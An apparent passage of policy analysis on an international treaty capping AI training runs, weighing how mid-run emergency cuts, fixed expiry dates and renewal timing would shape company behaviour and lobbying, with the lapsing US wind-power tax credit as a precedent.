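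An emergency cut to the cap could make a training run illegal halfway through. The treaty could normally let companies finish runs that inspectors had already approved. This would have little downside under a low cap, since the permitted runs would be short. The technical body should still be able to stop an approved run if it poses an immediate danger. For ordinary changes, a published timetable with several months' notice would give companies most of the certainty they need.

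A fixed expiry date also lets lobbyists plan ahead, and Finke warns that outside groups could coordinate their efforts around the renewal decision. Developers with the largest clusters would have the most to gain from ending the cap, and they would have five years to prepare their case. If they had already bought chips for larger runs, they could argue that renewal would waste billions of dollars and eliminate jobs.

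Some developers would lobby for the cap to end, but a company whose very large model predated the treaty might prefer to keep it, and could present this commercial interest as concern for safety. Governments would therefore need evidence from people with no stake in whether the cap ends.

Repeated expiry dates can change when an industry builds. The US Congress let a tax credit for wind power lapse at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003. Developers hurried to finish projects before each deadline, and new installations fell by more than 70 percent in each following year. The industry also lobbied for each renewal. If a cap on AI training were about to expire, companies would instead delay their largest runs until afterwards, and many of those runs could then begin in the same week.

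Making the renewal decision a year before the term ended would give companies time to adjust and inspectors time to prepare, but the lobbying would just begin earlier. Raising the cap in steps would do more to reduce lobbying, because companies would have less at stake on any single date.
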